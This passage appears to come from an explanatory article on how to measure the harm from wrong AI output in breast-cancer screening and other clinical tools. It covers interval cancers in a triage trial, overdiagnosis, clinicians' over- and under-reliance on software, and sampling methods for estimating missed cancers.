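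These are good results for the programme as a whole. They don't show that wrong output was harmless, because the trial counted all interval cancers together, regardless of why screening had missed them. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. A loss of 0.38 cancers per 1,000 women, as in the screening example, would be about 20 cancers in the AI group. If AI had caused radiologists to miss 20 cancers that later appeared between screenings, but had prevented 31 other interval cancers, the totals would be the same as if it had caused none and prevented 11.

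The triage also makes it harder to tell why a cancer was missed. If the AI gave a cancer a low score, one radiologist read the examination instead of two. The radiologist could have missed the cancer because the low score was reassuring, or a second radiologist could have caught it. Reviewing the 82 women's mammograms could show which cancers were visible and which the AI had left unmarked, but not what the radiologists would have decided without the AI.

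The gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have appeared as interval cancers. The next screening round might have found them, some might never have caused illness, and part of the difference could be due to chance. Treating each additional cancer found as equal to one that a radiologist missed because of wrong AI output could make the balance look better or worse for patients than it is. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

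### Records from routine care

Physicians in routine care failed to correct some false computer diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, but clinicians can also give software too little weight. The Strasbourg paper cites a Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which radiologists discussing whether to recall a woman gave less weight to an AI's flag than to a radiologist's.

A hospital cannot assume that a tool will make errors at the rate its developer reported. The NHS evaluation ran Google's AI on 9,266 cases at 12 sites without influencing care. The AI's scores differed enough from those in the earlier data that the threshold needed recalibrating. If radiologists had been using the output, the number of wrong marks or missed cancers could have changed even though the software had not. Sánchez describes a sepsis prediction model, already used in hospitals, that performed poorly when outside researchers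 tested it. Its area under the curve was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

Routine records can link the AI's output, the clinician's decision and the patient's eventual diagnosis, which is enough to count how often clinicians agreed with a wrong result. But many of those clinicians would have made the same mistake unaided, as in the lung pathology trial. To estimate how many mistakes the AI's output caused, a programme could take a small random sample of examinations and have radiologists record a decision before they see the output. A sample of 10,000 women would include only about 12 with a cancer that the AI misses, so even a large programme would need years of records, or would have to pool its records with those of other programmes, to measure the loss precisely.
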